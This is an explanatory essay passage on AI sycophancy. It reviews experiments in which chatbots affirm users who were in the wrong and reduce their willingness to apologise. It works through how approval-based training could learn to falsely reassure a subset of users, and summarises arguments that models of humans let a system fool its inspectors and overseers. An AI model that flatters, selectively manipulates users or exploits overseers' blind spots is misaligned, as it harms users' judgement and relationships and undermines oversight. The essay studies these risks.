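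Real users may not react this way. Williams and colleagues also had a language model write backgrounds that hinted at which users were gullible, and real users might be much harder to tell apart. The researchers reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give such feedback. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show how easily a system could identify those people.

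### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattering advice has been easier to test on real people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases.

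The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after affirming replies than after critical ones.

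| | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and about 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical advice, compared with 50% after the affirming advice. Yet people rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% better, trusted the affirming chatbot more, and were more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would favour the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

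These experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in a later set of studies, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Blaming someone else and believing oneself to be in the right are different measures, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the later one suggests that affirmation alone has a smaller effect than the table implies.

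The same researchers ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those assigned a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those assigned a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it didn't remember earlier conversations. In a separate study, 54.6% of people who tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

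### Sycophancy in current models

Developers have reduced sycophancy since these experiments began, at least by their own measures. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and it improved on other subjects too.

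The newest figures come from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, which counts only excessive, unprompted praise, agreement or apology. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an average score of 1.60 for Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic was measuring its own products. The scores can't be compared with the Reddit figures, because people who make ordinary requests for guidance usually haven't been judged to be in the wrong by a whole forum. A low average can also hide rare but serious cases. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes another Anthropic analysis, of 1.5 million conversations, which found a small number that undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, although those users at first rated the conversations positively.

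### Influence without understanding

These findings support an argument that a system can influence people without understanding them:

1. Training that rewards a change in someone's judgement can find whatever produces that change.
2. Whatever produces the change need not be a good reason for it.
3. This kind of training doesn't require a causal model of the person.
4. A model's poor results on tests of theory of mind therefore don't limit how much it can influence people.

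Natural selection offers a precedent. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like a female bee, and male bees pollinate them while trying to mate with them. Plants with a slightly better imitation left more offspring, so the imitation improved over many generations, even though no orchid has an internal representation of a bee.

Training can't find *whatever* works, because it can reinforce only replies that the model sometimes produces, and only if the score registers their effect. There may also be little to find. 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* lists an interview with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier on why even superhuman AI won't be that persuasive. The modest size of many measured effects supports his view. The drop in social satisfaction over three weeks, for example, was 0.20 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic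 group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

However, small average effects can matter when millions of people use the same system, and an average doesn't show whether a few people are affected much more than the rest. Some effects are also larger, such as the shifts of about 14 to 20 percentage points that chatbots produced in the comparison with campaign advertisements. The evidence therefore supports the weaker premise that training on people's reactions can find some effective ways to change their judgements.

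The second premise is better supported. In a follow-up to the experiments on conflicts, researchers gave GPT-4o one fixed instruction to treat every user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", so its agreement didn't show whether a particular user had behaved well. Evaluators had a somewhat better reason to approve the programs that passed two simple tests, but still not a good enough one.

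Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not make them less influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to the chatbot that had the fixed instruction about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made them trust the chatbot less, but it did not significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

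The title of that study slightly overstates its results. The warnings lowered the two measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 to 0.09. The effect on belief wasn't statistically significant, but it isn't clearly smaller than the effect on trust, and the confidence intervals include reductions of up to about 0.20. The study shows that warnings don't remove most of flattery's influence, but they might remove a little. People may also fail to notice flattery when nobody warns them, as *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports from other research.

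Feedback can reward accuracy too. People's judgements of the programs had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs worked. Some of the users who tried three chatbots preferred the challenging one, and they were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. These results are consistent with the premise that persuasive features need not be good reasons. They suggest that training on approval is most likely to go wrong when people can't check an answer in the time they have, when its consequences appear only later, or when the accurate answer is unflattering.

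The training does not require a causal model, even to treat people differently. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 users rate an assistant, and 20 of them like false reassurance. An honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users. A falsely reassuring reply gets a thumbs-up from 90% of the 20, but from only 20% of the other 980.

| Policy | Thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 600 |
| Falsely reassuring with everyone | 214 |
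| Falsely reassuring with the 20 only | 606 |

The third policy earns the most approval, though by just 1%. To follow it, the assistant needs only a rough cue for recognising the 20 users. If all 20 tend to use a certain phrase, falsely reassuring everyone who uses it earns more approval than honesty, as long as fewer than 15 other people use it. The assistant doesn't have to represent why those users like reassurance or what happens to them afterwards. It might still come to represent these things if doing so helped it earn more approval. The premise doesn't rule this out, because it is only about what the training requires.

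A low score on theory of mind does not guarantee that a model has little influence. The MindGames results are direct evidence of this, since o3 persuaded human targets at least as well as ordinary people did but rarely won against a bot when it had to ask about the bot's values. Its losses to the bot also show that a lack of understanding can sometimes limit influence. Methods learned from one group of people may also fail on another. Finding out how much a model can influence people therefore requires measuring that influence directly.

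### Whether better models of people would help

If assistants can already influence people without understanding them, one response is to give assistants a better understanding of people. Suppose Maria left her brother out of a family lunch after they quarrelled about the petrol tax, and she asks a chatbot whether she was right. A system with an accurate causal model of her could foresee that agreeing with her would please her today but make her less likely to call him. It might notice that she thinks he opposes the tax out of selfishness, and suggest she ask him about his fuel bill. It could also appeal to reasons that matter to her, such as wanting her children to see their uncle. The warning-label study similarly recommends that chatbots ask questions to help people think through a situation instead of immediately taking their side.

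The same knowledge would help a system designed to keep her as a customer. It could infer that she feels guilty about the lunch and that relieving the guilt would bring her back. Some evidence already suggests that a better model of the listener makes a system better at whatever its training rewards. In the experiments with small debating models, estimates of the opponent's views made the persuaders more effective, and the reward did not depend on whether the claim was true.

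In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers of future AI systems with general abilities should be cautious about using human models. They define "human model" broadly enough to include a model that predicts only whether people will approve of something, so a reward model counts even if it contains nothing about beliefs or desires.

Their main worry is that such models make it harder to check a system's work. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's public transport and people who inspect its proposals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible designs are good, and all 100 look good to the inspectors. Of the 900 bad designs, 90 also look good. A system that models only what people approve of will pick at random from the 190 that look good, so a proposal that passes inspection has a 53% chance of being good. A system that models transport but not the inspectors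 might propose a good design 80% of the time and a random bad one otherwise. Only a tenth of its bad designs look good, so a proposal that passes has a 98% chance of being good. The same inspection provides much stronger evidence when the system hasn't been trained to pass it. Wen and colleagues later found this problem with real evaluators.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system that can predict its overseers' mistakes could exploit them, so a bug in its goals would be more dangerous than the same bug in a system that knows only physics. They also raise more speculative risks, including that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. They don't consider these arguments decisive, and acknowledge that it is hard even to tell a system what to do without giving it some information about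 people.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation in which Scott Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant said he was less worried that a system would suddenly switch from modelling people to manipulating them than that overseers would be unable to tell the two apart. He thought researchers might, with 20 years of effort, learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is trying to help or manipulate them.

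Shah agreed that manipulation would be harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on whether people supply the feedback. A system that people train to solve physics problems may learn little about them, while one that sells products has to learn a lot. He conceded that a system will probably learn something about its judges if they evaluate its reasoning as well as its results. In a summary of the debate, Shah wrote that this kind of oversight could greatly improve safety, but that avoiding human models would rule it out and make many useful tasks hard. He favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering over sales and marketing, but put more hope in oversight. Garrabrant thought both approaches deserved effort and that researchers had neglected the one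 that avoids human models.

Much of this choice has already been made for today's assistants. Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human text to produce models of people, and giving advice requires such models. Developers can still decide how much personal information to supply and whether to improve a model's predictions of individuals. One of the transcript's readers suggested a compromise, a system with deliberately limited social understanding and unrestricted ability in physical tasks. That might suit an engineering system, but it would make a poor adviser. It also wouldn't prevent flattery, which doesn't require a model of Maria in particular. Limiting a system's knowledge of people mainly protects them from manipulation that depends on that knowledge.

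### Acts, expectations and reflection

Even a developer who wants an accurate model of people has to decide whether it should predict what they do, what others expect them to do, or what they would want on reflection. For example, Maria may put off calling her brother for weeks, while he may expect her to call by Sunday. If she thought it over calmly, she might want to call tonight.

A health agency that wants to know how many people will get vaccinated needs a model of what people do. A system that assumes people act more rationally than they do, as GPT-4o did with gambles, will mislead the agency. But a model of what people expect of each other is useful for communication. If Maria's brother takes her silence as a sign that she is still angry, a chatbot needs to account for that inference to help her write to him, even if she has only been busy. Neither model is enough for giving advice.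 A chatbot that correctly predicts that Maria will put off a phone call shouldn't conclude that she wants help putting it off.

Kumar and Garrabrant treat what people want on reflection as the real goal, and approval as one of several imperfect ways to estimate it. These reflective preferences are the hardest of the three to measure. Existing data record what people did and said, but rarely what they would have endorsed with more time and information. Different ways of reflecting may also lead the same person to different conclusions.

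Even if developers ask people again a month later, the advice may have changed the judgement they want to use as a check. If a chatbot convinces Maria that she was right about the lunch, she may still approve of its advice a month later because she still believes it. Telling her that the chatbot flatters everyone might not correct this, judging by the experiment with warning labels. A better test would be to show Maria her brother's account of the quarrel before asking what she thinks of the advice, because the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to mention the other person.
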